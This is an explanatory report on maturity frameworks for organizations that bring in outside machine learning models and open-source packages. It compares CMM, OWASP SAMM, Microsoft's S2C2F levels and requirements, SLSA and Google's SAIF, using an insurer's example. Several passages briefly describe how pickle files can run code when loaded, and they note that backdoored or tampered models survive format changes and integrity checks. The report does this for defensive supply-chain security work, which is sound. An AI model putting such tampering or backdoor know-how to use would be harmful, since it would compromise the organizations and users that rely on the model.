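# Maturity frameworks for organizations that use outside machine learning models

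## What does it mean to grade the intake of outside models?

Many organizations now build products on outside models, meaning machine learning models that they use but did not train themselves. For example, a team at an insurance company might want a tool that summarizes customers' letters. Training a model for this would cost far more than the tool is worth, so an engineer goes to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models (a model hub), picks a model that many others have downloaded, fetches it with a line of code and connects it to the claims system. The job may take an afternoon. A manager, customer or auditor may later want to know how carefully the team brought the model in, and several frameworks offer either a scale for rating this or a list of advice.

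Most of a model download consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. There are often billions of them, stored in one or more large files. A configuration file gives the number and size of the model's layers, which the software needs to arrange the weights. The download also includes a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model works on. Some downloads include Python code, usually because the standard libraries do not support the model's design.

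The engineer normally gets no training data, little or none of the training code and no record of the training run, which is why people call such a release an open-weight model. Google (2024), in slides on its own secure development of AI, listed the questions that this leaves with the user: whether the model's creator followed safe development practices, which code and datasets went into the training, who published the model, and whether someone could have swapped it for a tampered version during training or after publication. The user can't answer these questions by opening the weights file, because it holds only numbers.

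### Packages, hubs and files that run code

Software teams have faced a version of this problem for years. They build programs largely from packages, reusable pieces of software that a tool fetches by name from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Model hubs work in much the same way and share some of the same dangers, such as a malicious upload whose name closely resembles that of a popular package or model.

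Depending on the file format, loading a model can run code, which people expect of a package but may not expect of something that looks like data. Python's pickle format, long the default for models made with the PyTorch library, stores an object as a sequence of small instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* explains that the dangerous instructions are those that import a function by name and those that call it with arguments supplied by the file. The function can be `exec`, which runs any text it receives as Python code. The page demonstrates this by inserting such a call into a harmless pickle file containing one line of text. When the file is loaded, the inserted code prints a taunt, and the original text then comes out intact. An attacker would insert something worse, and a user who checked only that the model worked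 might notice nothing.

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to store a model as plain numbers, with no code for the loader to run. Its *Model safety* page describes the contents as pure data, which the loader copies into memory. This removes only the danger of code running when the file is loaded. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger, is stored in the numbers themselves, so changing the file format does not remove it.

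The older pickle format is still in use, although its dangers are well known. *Never a dill moment* (2021), by the security firm Trail of Bits, quoted a warning from Python's documentation: "Only unpickle data you trust." The firm's *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described pickle files as a pervasive security problem. Hugging Face scans uploads for viruses and displays the functions that a pickle file imports, but warns users that the scan is not foolproof. PyTorch offers a restricted loader, but it prevents 15% of files on Hugging Face from loading, according to *SafePickle* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious pickle files that takes the figure from earlier work. A team that wants one of those models has to decide whether to weaken the protection, convert the file or choose another model.

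### What a user can check

The most basic check is for integrity, which means that a file is exactly the one its publisher released. A user can test this by computing a digest, a short fingerprint derived from every byte of the file, and comparing it with the publisher's digest. If the two match, the file is the same. A publisher can also sign a file cryptographically so that users can confirm who released it. Hugging Face supports signatures on uploads but cautions that a signature establishes where a file came from and does not guarantee that the file is safe. Digests have the same limit, because they will match even if the publisher trained a backdoor into the model.

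Provenance is a record of where an artifact came from and how it was made. SLSA's *Tracks* page, part of an industry specification for software supply chains, divides it into three parts: who built the artifact, by what process, and from what inputs. An attestation is a statement about an artifact, such as a provenance record, signed by a named party. Complete provenance for a model would identify its training data and training code, which open-weight publishers usually withhold.

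A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) does the same for an AI system, so it also has to cover models and, where known, datasets. For the insurer's tool, an SBOM would list the libraries around the model, and an AIBOM would add the model and its version. Neither list shows that the components are safe, but an AIBOM helps later, for instance when a model is reported to be malicious and the company has to find out whether it runs that model anywhere.

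### How good practices became levels

A team can use or neglect digests, signatures and inventories. A maturity model sorts practices like these, drawn from what well-run organizations do, into levels. Each organization gets the level whose requirements it meets.

The idea came to software from manufacturing. Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality is Free* contained a grid of five stages through which companies adopt quality practices. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) recounts that Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the grid to software, and that Humphrey took it to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986 and added maturity levels. The US government had asked for a way to assess its software contractors. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 20*, Humphrey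 recalled that he and colleagues at MITRE, a research organization, first listed about a hundred practices they expected of any competent software team, then came up with the five levels. He wanted them fairly abstract because he did not want government buyers telling contractors how to plan their work.

At the first level of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), Initial, success depends on individual effort. A Repeatable organization has basic project management and can repeat earlier successes. A Defined one has a documented standard process that all its projects adapt, a Managed one measures that process, and an Optimizing one uses the measurements to improve it. Every level above the first has several "key process areas", and an organization reaches a level only when it meets every goal in each of that level's areas.

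Paulk and colleagues justified this strictness using practices such as peer code review, which belongs to the third level but can benefit an organization at the first. They argued that without the management discipline of the second level, organizations abandon such practices as soon as they come under schedule or cost pressure, which is when they need them most. Support for this argument was uneven. They called the top two levels "relatively unknown territory" and explained that they had defined them largely by analogy with other industries, since few software organizations had reached them. They also complained that users too often mistook the accompanying questionnaire for the model itself.

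Many later frameworks are based on the scheme. *Characterizing machine learning process* (Akkiraju, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), written at IBM, reinterprets the CMM for companies that develop machine learning models, with stages from collecting data to running the finished model. Much of that work, such as labelling data and choosing a network, is finished before the insurer's engineer goes to the hub.

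### Cumulative levels and averaged scores

The CMM's levels are cumulative, so an organization that misses one requirement at a low level stays below that level, however many higher-level requirements it meets. OWASP, an open community for application security, dropped a similar rule from its Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which grades how organizations build secure software. Assessors used to score each practice at the highest level the organization had completed, adding a plus sign for any work beyond it. OWASP's *Software Assurance Maturity Model* (2017) replaced this with fractional scores that give credit for all related work. OWASP wanted to show gradual improvement and spare assessors from arguing over whether to mark "yes" or "no" when the answer lay in between.

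Under the current method, described in *SAMM Scoring* (Hovsepyan, 2025), each answer scores 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how widely the organization follows the practice. The assessor adds up three answers for each of two streams of activity and averages the two sums. Suppose a team has formally described how it builds some of its applications (0.25), knows the dependencies of most of its applications (1) and does nothing else in that area. Its score is (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625 out of a possible 3.

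The Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F), which Microsoft wrote for the intake of open-source packages, has 25 requirements. Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* places six at Level 1, seven at Level 2, and six each at Levels 3 and 4. A grader who applies these levels strictly can rank teams in the opposite order from one who ignores the levels and takes the share of requirements met.

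| Team | Requirements met | Strict level | Share of the 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All except the inventory of components, a Level 1 item | None | 24/25 = 96% |
| B | All of Levels 1 and 2, nothing above | Level 2 | 13/25 = 52% |
| C | All of Level 1, nothing above | Level 1 | 6/25 = 24% |

Team A ranks last under the strict rule and first under the other. The strict result is easy to defend here, because a team without an inventory cannot know whether it has scanned everything it runs. It would be harder to defend if the team had instead skipped the scan for software licences, which also belongs to Level 1. Skipping that scan may cause legal trouble, but it does not make a malware scan less effective. Cumulative grading therefore seems sound only to the extent that the lower requirements support the higher ones, which has to be argued for each item.

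Averages have the opposite weakness, because a score of 96% doesn't show which requirement is missing. They also encourage what Hovsepyan calls score chasing, in which organizations pursue a high number whether or not their risks call for it. He proposes setting a target for each activity and counting only the shortfalls, so that exceeding one target doesn't make up for missing another. The team with 0.625 sets targets that add up to 3.5 points and falls short of them by 2.25, which puts it at 1 − 2.25/3.5, or about 36%, of its target. But the team chooses its own targets, and modest ones produce a flattering percentage. Another option is to give no overall grade. OWASP's *Using the SCVS*, guidance for a standard on verifying software components, allows an organization to be at different levels in different categories.

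### Publishers and users

Frameworks also differ in whose practices they examine. A producer-side framework sets requirements for whoever builds and publishes a component. The main one for software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). The publisher's build system issues provenance, a record of how the software was built, and each higher level makes tampering harder. The current version, 1.2, has separate tracks of levels for building software and managing source code.

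A consumption-side framework sets requirements for whoever uses a component, while a production-side framework sets them for whoever publishes it. White and Wheeler (2022) drew this distinction in *OpenSSF Expands Supply Chain Integrity Efforts with S2C2F*, when the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, adopted Microsoft's S2C2F. They recommended using it together with SLSA, a production-side framework, because S2C2F requires a user to have provenance for every dependency, and a publisher who follows SLSA supplies provenance that the user has reason to trust.

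Users would still have work to do even if publishers did their part, and most publishers do not. SLSA's *Dependency Track*, a working draft, acknowledges that most open-source projects publish no SLSA attestations for their users to verify. Where attestations do exist, their signatures protect only the users who check them. A publisher's good practice also can't help a user who picks the wrong publisher. SLSA leaves out organizations that set out to produce malicious software, and it does not directly address lookalike names, such as that of the malicious package that an attacker uploaded to imitate Browserify, a JavaScript tool. Someone who trained a backdoor into a model on a well-secured system could presumably issue flawless provenance for it. Finally, there are tasks that no publisher can do for the user, such as keeping the insurer's inventory, replacing the model in the insurer's product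 or deciding whom to call when something goes wrong.

The distinction between the two kinds is becoming less clear. The draft Dependency Track would add three levels to SLSA for organizations that use other people's software. It borrows the parts of S2C2F that a signed record can prove and leaves out the rest, such as incident response plans. The draft covers only what enters a product while a team is building it, so it seems to exclude a model that the finished product downloads at startup.

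Some guidance for users has no levels at all. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) consists of six elements, among them extending existing security foundations to AI and automating defences, and Google's slides attach no grade to any of them. S2C2F, by contrast, includes a procedure for assessing an organization's maturity, according to OpenSSF's *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F) Project* page. Unlike general advice, levels set a standard that an organization can fail to meet, so a customer can write "Level 3" into a contract. But levels are harder to write, because the requirements have to be definite enough for two assessors to reach the same answer. It also matters who wants the grade. The Software Engineering Institute had one method for organizations that wanted to find their own weaknesses and another for buyers choosing a contractor. The insurer has little reason to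 flatter itself when it uses a grade to look for gaps, but more reason to do so when it shows the grade to a customer.

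## How does OpenSSF's S2C2F assign its four levels?

S2C2F grew out of rules that Microsoft had applied to its own developers since 2019. According to Microsoft (2022), the company first shared them publicly on August 4, 2022, as the Open Source Software-Supply Chain Security (OSS-SSC) Framework. OpenSSF's *S2C2F incubation stage*, in which the project's leaders argued for its present status, dates the contribution to OpenSSF to the same month, but the handover seems to have taken longer. Minutes that OpenSSF keeps with the specification show that participants were still voting on September 20 on which working group to approach, and White and Wheeler announced the adoption on November 16.

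The framework became a full OpenSSF project on February 1, 2024. In June 2026 OpenSSF listed it as "Incubating", a stage between "Sandbox" and "Graduated", while SLSA had already graduated. The Linux Foundation, OpenSSF's parent body, counted 38 contributors from 17 organizations in early 2026. However, three of the four maintainers named in the incubation document work at Microsoft, and the fourth works at Bloomberg. At the end of 2025, the latest version in the specification's change record was still 1.1, from October 2022.

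S2C2F covers open-source software that developers bring into their work, such as packages from npm or PyPI, and a separate draft would extend it to AI. It gives no guidance on securing the code an organization writes or the servers that build it. OpenSSF is inconsistent about containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The specification's introduction includes them, but according to the project's FAQ, only the general practices apply to them, not the detailed implementation guide.

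### Three ideas and eight practices

OpenSSF builds the framework on three ideas. The first is to control all the outside software that developers bring in. They can fetch a package from a registry, clone a whole code repository, download a file by hand or paste in code they found. A scanner that covers only one of these routes misses software that arrives by the others, so under S2C2F every team should bring in software by the same process.

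The second idea is continuous improvement, which is why the framework has levels. Organizations are also supposed to re-examine their controls regularly as new threats appear, although the 25 requirements include no check that they do.

The third is scale. Microsoft's *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F)* describes the framework as workable without a central internal registry or a central governing body. OpenSSF argues that a central registry needs a team to run it and fails as soon as one developer goes straight to the public registry. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, contrasts this with guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which recommends a central registry. The newsletter expects OpenSSF's argument to appeal to decentralized organizations.

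The third idea is hard to reconcile with some of the requirements. Level 1 requires a repository manager, a server that stores local copies of packages, and Level 3 limits developers to a curated feed. Letting teams each run their own store partly resolves this. In June 2023, participants at an OpenSSF meeting noted that Microsoft itself has no single repository for open-source software and no office that approves packages in advance. But someone still has to decide what to allow in the curated feed, so some central work remains even without a central registry.

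The eight practices follow a package from its arrival to its repair. OpenSSF pairs each one with sample threats:

- **Ingest.** The organization keeps its own copies of packages and source code in case the public source disappears. In 2016 left-pad, a tiny JavaScript package, vanished from npm, and software that depended on it stopped building.
- **Scan.** Tools look for known vulnerabilities, malware and other problems. One of OpenSSF's examples is event-stream, a package that acquired a malicious dependency and stole bitcoins.
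- **Inventory.** The organization records where it uses each package. When researchers found a critical flaw in the logging package log4j, response teams needed to know which of their services ran it.
- **Update.** Teams replace vulnerable versions before attackers can exploit them. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in the server-management tool SaltStack within three days of its announcement, so OpenSSF suggests aiming to patch in under 72 hours.
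- **Audit.** The organization checks that the software it runs came through the official route and traces it back to its source. This is meant to expose both the well-meaning developer who takes a shortcut and the intruder who plants malware.
- **Enforce.** The organization blocks such shortcuts, for example by making a build fail if it fetches a package from an unapproved source.
- **Rebuild.** The organization compiles important packages from source code itself, because an attacker who controls the publisher's build server can insert code that never appears in the public source. Attackers did this to CCleaner, a system-cleaning program.
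- **Fix and upstream.** If a package's maintainer cannot repair a serious flaw in time, the organization makes a private fix and confidentially offers it to the maintainer (the "upstream" project).

### The 25 requirements

OpenSSF divides the practices into requirements and gives each requirement a level. The table shows the level at which each first applies. Microsoft also marks each requirement at every higher level, so an organization at Level 3 has to meet 19 requirements.

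| First applies at | Identifier | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | ING-1 | Use public package managers that the organization trusts |
| Level 1 | ING-2 | Keep local copies of packages in a repository manager |
| Level 1 | SCA-1 | Scan for known vulnerabilities |
| Level 1 | SCA-2 | Scan for software licences |
| Level 1 | INV-1 | Maintain an automated inventory of open-source software |
| Level 1 | UPD-1 | Update vulnerable packages manually |
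| Level 2 | SCA-3 | Scan for software that no longer receives updates |
| Level 2 | INV-2 | Have an incident response plan |
| Level 2 | UPD-2 | Automate updates |
| Level 2 | UPD-3 | Show known vulnerabilities to the people reviewing a code change |
| Level 2 | AUD-2 | Audit whether developers use the approved route |
| Level 2 | AUD-3 | Check each package's integrity by signature or digest |
| Level 2 | ENF-1 | Configure package sources securely |
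| Level 3 | ING-3 | Be able to block known malicious packages with a deny list |
| Level 3 | ING-4 | Keep an internal copy of all source code |
| Level 3 | SCA-4 | Scan for malware |
| Level 3 | SCA-5 | Look proactively for undiscovered flaws and backdoors |
| Level 3 | AUD-1 | Verify provenance |
| Level 3 | ENF-2 | Make developers use a curated feed |
| Level 4 | AUD-4 | Validate the SBOMs of incoming packages |
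| Level 4 | REB-1 | Rebuild packages in a trusted environment, or confirm that a rebuild gives the same result |
| Level 4 | REB-2 | Sign the rebuilt packages |
| Level 4 | REB-3 | Generate SBOMs for the rebuilt packages |
| Level 4 | REB-4 | Sign those SBOMs |
| Level 4 | FIX-1 | Fix a severe flaw privately and send the fix to the maintainer |

OpenSSF's specification and Microsoft's implementation guide assign the same level to each of the 25 requirements, though Microsoft calls FIX-1 "PRI-1". Microsoft's summary page, *Secure Software Supply Chain Framework Practices*, differs more significantly, placing digest checks among the practices for Levels 3 and 4, whereas both full lists require them from Level 2. An assessor should therefore work from the specification.

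Two requirements depend on conditions that OpenSSF leaves outside the framework. UPD-3 assumes that someone other than the author reviews every code change, and REB-1 assumes that the organization has already secured its build servers. A company without code review would have to introduce it to reach Level 2, even though code review is not one of the 25 requirements.

### Why each requirement sits where it does

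OpenSSF sets levels by judgement, without a formula. It asks contributors who propose a requirement to assess whether it is "realistic or aspirational" and to suggest a level that fits the existing themes. Each theme combines judgements about how common a practice is, what it costs and which attackers it is meant to stop.

Level 1 contains what OpenSSF considers the industry's most common open-source security practices. Microsoft describes it as a minimum governance program. Level 2 is mainly about responding faster to known flaws. Automated updates shorten the time between when a flaw is announced and when it is fixed, and warnings during code review keep some vulnerable packages out of the product. At both levels, the typical danger is a flaw that has already been published.

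Level 3 deals with packages that are malicious or contain flaws nobody has yet reported. Malware scans have to happen before the download, since malicious code may do damage on a developer's machine. Finding unreported flaws requires the source code, so ING-4, which covers keeping an internal copy of it, is also in Level 3.

Level 4 is for attacks on the build process. OpenSSF attributes these attacks to the most sophisticated adversaries, thinks they may be infrequent, and considers the cost of this level high relative to the risk. Rebuilding packages also causes problems, such as naming the rebuilt package so that it does not clash with the original and getting every developer to use the right one.

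This explains why Microsoft calls Level 3 "the objective for framework adoption" and Level 4 "an aspirational North Star". OpenSSF likewise bases claims of S2C2F compliance on the Level 3 requirements. It accepts that projects within one organization will be at different levels, and recommends Level 4 for the most critical dependencies of the most critical projects. Participants had asked for more clarity on both points in September 2022, shortly before version 1.1.

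OpenSSF's list of threats gives another reason to aim for Level 3. It contains 14 threats, each with the requirements that counter it and the level at which an organization has all of those requirements in place. Counting them up gives the following:

| Level reached | Threats fully countered, on OpenSSF's mapping | Threats added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 14 | A change of licence |
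| 2 | 4 of 14 | Accidental vulnerabilities, a compromised download mirror, software past its end of life |
| 3 | 11 of 14 | Lookalike names, hijacked accounts, deliberate backdoors and four others |
| 4 | 14 of 14 | A compromised compiler, tampering after the build, flaws that the maintainer has not fixed in time |

Level 1 is more useful than this count suggests. An organization that stops there has complete protection only against a legal problem, but its scans and manual updates do some good against accidental vulnerabilities, even though OpenSSF credits only the Level 2 versions. Level 2 may also prevent more incidents than its three additional threats suggest, because White and Wheeler describe compromised and malicious packages as much less common than the problems addressed at lower levels. The mapping is OpenSSF's own, and one commenter objected that the integrity check listed against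 a compromised mirror of phpMyAdmin, a database tool, did not seem to counter that attack.

### One package at each level

Suppose the insurer's web team wants to add ua-parser-js, a JavaScript package that identifies a visitor's browser, to its customer portal.

At Level 1, the team's package manager fetches ua-parser-js from npm through the company's repository manager, which saves a copy. A scanner checks the version against public vulnerability databases and reads its licence. An automated inventory records that the portal uses it. If someone later reports a flaw, a developer installs the corrected version by hand.

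At Level 2, the team also keeps a lock file, which records the exact version and its digest so a later build can't fetch something different unnoticed. A colleague who reviews the change sees a warning if the version has known vulnerabilities. A tool such as Dependabot proposes updates automatically, another tool checks that the package still has active support, and the company has a written plan for removing the package in an emergency.

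A Level 3 team scans the package for malware before any developer can download it. It traces the package to its public code repository, keeps a copy of the source and examines it for backdoors. If the package is malicious, the company adds it to a deny list so that no team can fetch it. At Level 4, the company itself builds ua-parser-js from source, generates an SBOM for the build and signs both.

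The difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters for this package because an attacker once took over its npm account and uploaded a malicious version without touching the public code repository. A vulnerability scanner can't flag such a version until someone reports it. A digest check doesn't help a team that adopts the new version either, because the file matches the one npm distributes. OpenSSF's listed countermeasures are provenance checks, a curated feed and malware scanning, all at Level 3.

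Level 2 might slightly increase the risk from a malicious release, because an update tool could propose that release within hours, while a developer working by hand might not look for weeks. OpenSSF describes UPD-2, which automates updates, as a way to patch known vulnerabilities, and a team that uses the tool only for those patches avoids much of the danger. But a team that follows the levels in order automates its updates before it starts scanning for malware, so it would be sensible to adopt SCA-4, the malware scan, earlier.

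### How an organization finds its level

OpenSSF's assessment has three steps, and the organization can carry out all of them itself.

1. **Prepare.** The assessor learns the framework well enough to discuss it with engineers and picks a varied sample of development teams from across the company.
2. **Interview.** The assessor asks the teams how they handle open-source software. OpenSSF supplies 21 example questions, including where the packages come from, how quickly the team fixes known vulnerabilities, and whether it can block a malicious package.
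3. **Plan improvements.** The assessor compares the answers with the levels, and the company chooses a level to which it will bring all its teams, preferably by giving them the same tools and process.

This procedure calls only for interview answers as evidence. OpenSSF does not tell the assessor to inspect settings or logs, and it provides no key for turning answers into a level. None of the 21 example questions covers licences, end-of-life software or provenance, so an assessor who used only these questions could not establish that a team had met Level 1, let alone Level 3.

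The assessor also has to decide how widely a team must follow a practice before it counts. OpenSSF wants the assessment to cover the whole organization but has no rule for combining teams' levels. If the insurer's web team is at Level 3 and its claims team is at Level 1, the company could report the level of its weakest team, its typical team or, less honestly, its best one. Anyone who receives the grade should ask which one it refers to.

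OpenSSF's example set-ups for the code-hosting services GitHub and GitLab indicate what might count as proof. Each is meant to take a project to Level 3, mostly with the service's own features. GitHub users can enforce a deny list by blocking any change that adds a component with a published vulnerability, because GitHub also publishes entries for malicious components. The GitLab guide lists deny-list enforcement as "Not Available", so a strict assessor would keep a team there below Level 3 until it bought or built an additional tool. For provenance, both guides suggest recording the repository and exact revision that a package came from, then add "GitBOM? SBOM?", so OpenSSF had apparently not settled the matter.

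S2C2F's requirements are still more concrete than those of many frameworks. Bloomberg compared several frameworks for internal use, and Tom Bedford, who works there, called S2C2F the "most granular, and least ambiguous" of them. He said its levels let the company set a baseline and build on it. Bedford is also one of the project's maintainers, but according to the minutes, he made the comparison while Bloomberg was still evaluating the alternatives.

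OpenSSF's assessment process includes no outside check and leads to no certificate. The specification says an organization can "objectively claim compliance", but the organization makes that claim for itself. OpenSSF has wanted to change this for some time, and expects teams eventually to issue attestations that they conform to the requirements, in a format it has yet to decide. OpenSSF's *S2C2F Attestation Schema and Tool* describes a program, begun at a Microsoft hackathon in 2023, that checks a GitHub repository against the requirements and writes the results in OSCAL, a machine-readable format from NIST. Those results would be better evidence than an interview, at least for requirements that are reflected in a repository's settings. Progress appears to have been slow, however. Ecosyste.ms' *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F) OSCAL Catalog and tool*, an entry in an index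 of open-source projects, shows that as of March 2025 the code had last been changed in May 2024.

The project has also discussed an international standard since October 2022, and its roadmap still listed one as a goal at the end of 2025. A standard could give customers something firmer to cite in a contract, but someone would still have to check that suppliers met it.

### Who repairs a vulnerable package?

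S2C2F leaves most of the repair work to the organization, which is a weakness in a framework that grades how well organizations deal with vulnerable software. None of the 25 requirements sets a deadline. The 72-hour target is only an aspiration, so a team that takes two months to install a corrected version by hand can still meet UPD-1. In one OpenSSF scenario, a team has three vulnerable packages that would each take substantial work to upgrade. The team starts with the most widely deployed one, and OpenSSF does not specify how soon it must address the others.

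The problem is worse when no corrected version exists. Level 3 requires an organization to look for undiscovered flaws and report them to the maintainer, but the ability to fix them privately comes only at Level 4, with FIX-1. A company at the recommended level may know about a serious flaw and have to wait for the maintainer to fix it. Participants at the June 2023 meeting complained that maintainers often ignore or reject security fixes. They considered taking over a copy of the neglected project or persuading its main users to switch to another. But they thought it inappropriate to copy everything and concluded that they needed a better way.

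OpenSSF places private fixes after rebuilding in its sequence of practices, and rebuilding is itself a Level 4 practice. The project's FAQ describes a private fix as a temporary measure for extreme cases and expects an organization to return to the public version once the maintainer has repaired it. This makes practical sense, because a company that keeps private versions of many packages has to maintain them all. According to a 2022 report that White and Wheeler cite by Sonatype, a company that sells supply-chain security tools, 95.5% of downloads of known-vulnerable packages had a safe version available. This makes the gap look smaller, because in those cases the organization needed to choose a different version, which the requirements at Levels 1 and 2 encourage, rather than write a fix.

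S2C2F may require more for updates and repairs than its alternatives do. OpenSSF compared its requirements with six other sets of guidance, including SLSA and two NIST publications, and listed no counterpart in any of them for the three update requirements or for FIX-1. The comparison may be incomplete, but the missing counterparts suggest that such frameworks commonly leave repairs to the user.

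Sonatype's figure shows that a safe version existed, but not that switching to it was easy. If a new version of ua-parser-js behaves differently and breaks the insurer's portal, the web team has to rewrite its own code before it can update. S2C2F comes closest to addressing this in one of the 21 interview questions, which is about whether the team tests its software for breaking changes.

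## What does Google's SAIF ask, and does it grade?

Google launched its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023. Google's *Why SAIF?* presents it as a public version of the framework the company uses to secure its own AI. Unlike S2C2F, which covers only bringing in open-source software, SAIF covers the whole life of an AI system, from collecting training data to filtering a chatbot's replies. Only a small part of the framework concerns outside models.

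Google's SAIF offers advice and a questionnaire that sorts risks into two lists. It doesn't grade organizations, because none of its guides or questionnaires defines maturity levels. The insurer can use SAIF to look for gaps, but the insurer's customers can't ask the company to reach a particular SAIF level.

### Six elements in no fixed order

The original framework consists of six elements. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a guide to applying them, gives each one a handful of tasks:

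1. Expand existing security to cover AI. The organization works out which of its current controls apply to AI systems, adds any that are missing, and keeps track of its code, training data and other supply chain assets.
2. Extend detection and response. Security staff learn which attacks threaten the organization's AI and plan for them, as well as for harmful output.
3. Automate defences. AI speeds up jobs such as analysing malware, while people make the important decisions.
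4. Harmonize controls. Teams settle on a small number of shared tools and security frameworks.
5. Adapt controls. Testers attack the organization's own AI systems (red teaming), and the organization uses their findings to improve its defences.
6. Put AI risks in their business context. The organization lists its models, assesses the risk of each use and agrees who is responsible for what.

Google describes the elements as levers and does not expect organizations to apply them in order, unlike the levels of a cumulative scale. Google sets no minimum. It expects an AI system that helps make decisions in healthcare or finance to need heavier protection than one used for marketing. The insurer's letter summarizer probably falls between the two, and the insurer has to decide how much protection it needs.

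The guide gives little advice on outside models. Google notes that using a third party's pre-built model has different implications from training one, for example for monitoring the model's behaviour, but does not explain them. Under the sixth element, it recommends policies for third-party risk and a clear division of responsibility, with developers, for instance, responsible for training on clean data. This advice is reasonable when the insurer buys a model from a supplier, but it helps less with a model from Hugging Face, because the publisher has usually made no commitments to the insurer.

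### The risk map and its two audiences

Google later added a map of 15 risks and the controls that reduce them. The *SAIF Map* divides AI development into four areas. The data area covers the sources, filtering and final selection of training data. The infrastructure area includes the software frameworks, the training process, and the systems that store and run models. The model area covers the model itself and the filters on its inputs and outputs. The application area covers the finished product and any agents, which are AI systems that can take actions for a user.

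Google's *Risks* defines the map's two audiences. Model creators train or develop models, and model consumers use models to build products. A company can be both. The SAIF Map page counts fine-tuning (training an existing model further) as creation, so the insurer would become a creator if it fine-tuned its downloaded model on old letters.

Google's *Controls* states who can implement each of SAIF's 24 controls. They divide as follows:

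| Who can implement them | Number of controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Creators only | 3 | Removing poisoned or sensitive training data |
| Creators, and consumers that store models | 4 | Inventory, access control, integrity, secure tooling |
| All creators and consumers | 11 | Filtering inputs and outputs, red teaming, incident response |
| Consumers only | 6 | Limiting what an agent may do |

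The four controls in the second row matter most for outside models. Many consumers send requests to a model on its owner's servers and never hold the model file. The insurer, however, has downloaded the weights, and Google's *SAIF risk map components* advises consumers who do this to consider the same storage risks as creators.

### What the questionnaire covers

SAIF's closest thing to an assessment is a free online questionnaire from 2024. Adkins and Venables announced it in *SAIF Risk Assessment* as a tool that produces an "instant and tailored checklist". The questionnaire, Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, has 13 questions. The first is about how the organization uses generative AI. Four cover training data and user data, and the rest cover the inventory, access controls, protection against tampering, vulnerabilities in supporting software, malicious queries, secure design, adversarial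 testing and agents.

None of these questions is specifically about outside models. The insurer never has to state where its model came from, who published it, what file format it uses, or whether anyone checked a signature or scanned the files for malware. Some of the general questions also apply to a downloaded model, such as whether the organization has a complete inventory of its models.

After the last question, the organization receives a report that sorts the 15 risks into those relevant to it and those it has mitigated. Each entry includes a short description and the related questions, and most also include suggested controls. The report gives no score, and the sorting is coarse because nine of the 15 risks have only one related question. For example, the only question about tampering with the systems that deploy a model is whether the organization checks its frameworks, libraries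 and hardware for vulnerabilities.

An organization can share its report, but the recipient would have to trust that the answers are accurate. Google does not collect the answers and describes the assessment as a way to "start conversations", for informational purposes only. It also advises people responsible for governance to track their progress regularly, but gives them no way to measure it. They could count the risks on each list, but the theft of a model and a slow service would count equally.

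Google's later SAIF material has no grades either. Google (2025), a paper for Google's cloud customers, covers the controls under the headings "what we do" and "what you should consider". Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a newer questionnaire about agents, has the same disclaimer as the earlier questionnaire.

### Following one risk from question to control

Model source tampering is the SAIF risk closest to the danger the insurer faces when it downloads a model. Google defines it as tampering with a model's source code, dependencies or weights, through a supply chain attack or an insider. It includes architecture backdoors, which an attacker hides in the definition of the network's structure and can survive full retraining. Google's real-world example is an attack on PyTorch in which a test version of the library installed a malicious dependency.

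Google's *SAIF Risk Map* shows where each risk enters, where someone might notice it and where an organization can reduce it. Tampering, for example, enters where model code, training frameworks or weights lack protection. If nobody notices it there, the only visible sign is a change in the model's behaviour during use.

The questionnaire has four questions on this risk:

- Does the organization have a complete inventory of its models, datasets and related code?
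- Does it restrict who can read or copy them?
- Can it ensure that nobody tampers with them undetected during development or deployment?
- Does it check its frameworks, libraries and hardware for vulnerabilities?

The report then recommends four controls, one for each question. The control for the third question is "Model and Data Integrity Management". Google's one-sentence description calls for "verifiably integrity-protected" data, code and models throughout development and deployment. It does not mention digests or signatures, both of which appear in S2C2F's AUD-3.

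Suppose the insurer's engineer downloads a malicious model from an account with a lookalike name, then adds it to the inventory, stores it on a restricted server, records its digest and keeps the surrounding libraries up to date. The engineer could answer yes to all four questions, and the report would presumably list the risk as mitigated, even though the model was malicious when it arrived. A stricter reader might answer no to the third question, because the insurer can't vouch for what happened while the publisher was developing the model. But on that reading, hardly any user of an outside model could answer yes.

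Google is also inconsistent about who should mitigate model source tampering. As of February 2026, its Risks page listed only creators as able to do so. Its Controls page also assigns all four relevant controls to consumers that store models. An engineer who read only the Risks page could reasonably conclude that the publisher was supposed to deal with tampering.

### Package controls in Google's white paper

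Google has treated the supply chain as part of SAIF's first element since at least October 2023, when it named model tampering and data poisoning among the threats that strong foundations should address (Google, 2023). *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a white paper in the SAIF series, went into much more detail and argued that controls developed for ordinary software could be reused for AI "without reinventing the wheel".

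Their argument depends on a broad definition of a build. A build takes some input files and settings and turns them into output files. Compiling a program fits this definition, and so does training a model, with datasets among the inputs and the model as the output. Controls that protect a build should therefore protect training too, with some additions:

| Control for packages | Use for models |
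|---|---|
| Track dependencies | Also track the datasets used in training |
| Track software licences | Also track copyright and other limits on the use of data |
| Sign the finished package | Sign the model, so that users can confirm that it comes unaltered from its producer |
| Issue signed provenance | Record what went into the model and how its creator produced it |

Dependency tracking is most useful after something has gone wrong. Log4j, the logging package with the critical flaw, was up to twelve layers deep in the software that relied on it, and its users struggled to find it. A model can also have hidden dependencies, for instance when its creator started from someone else's pretrained model.

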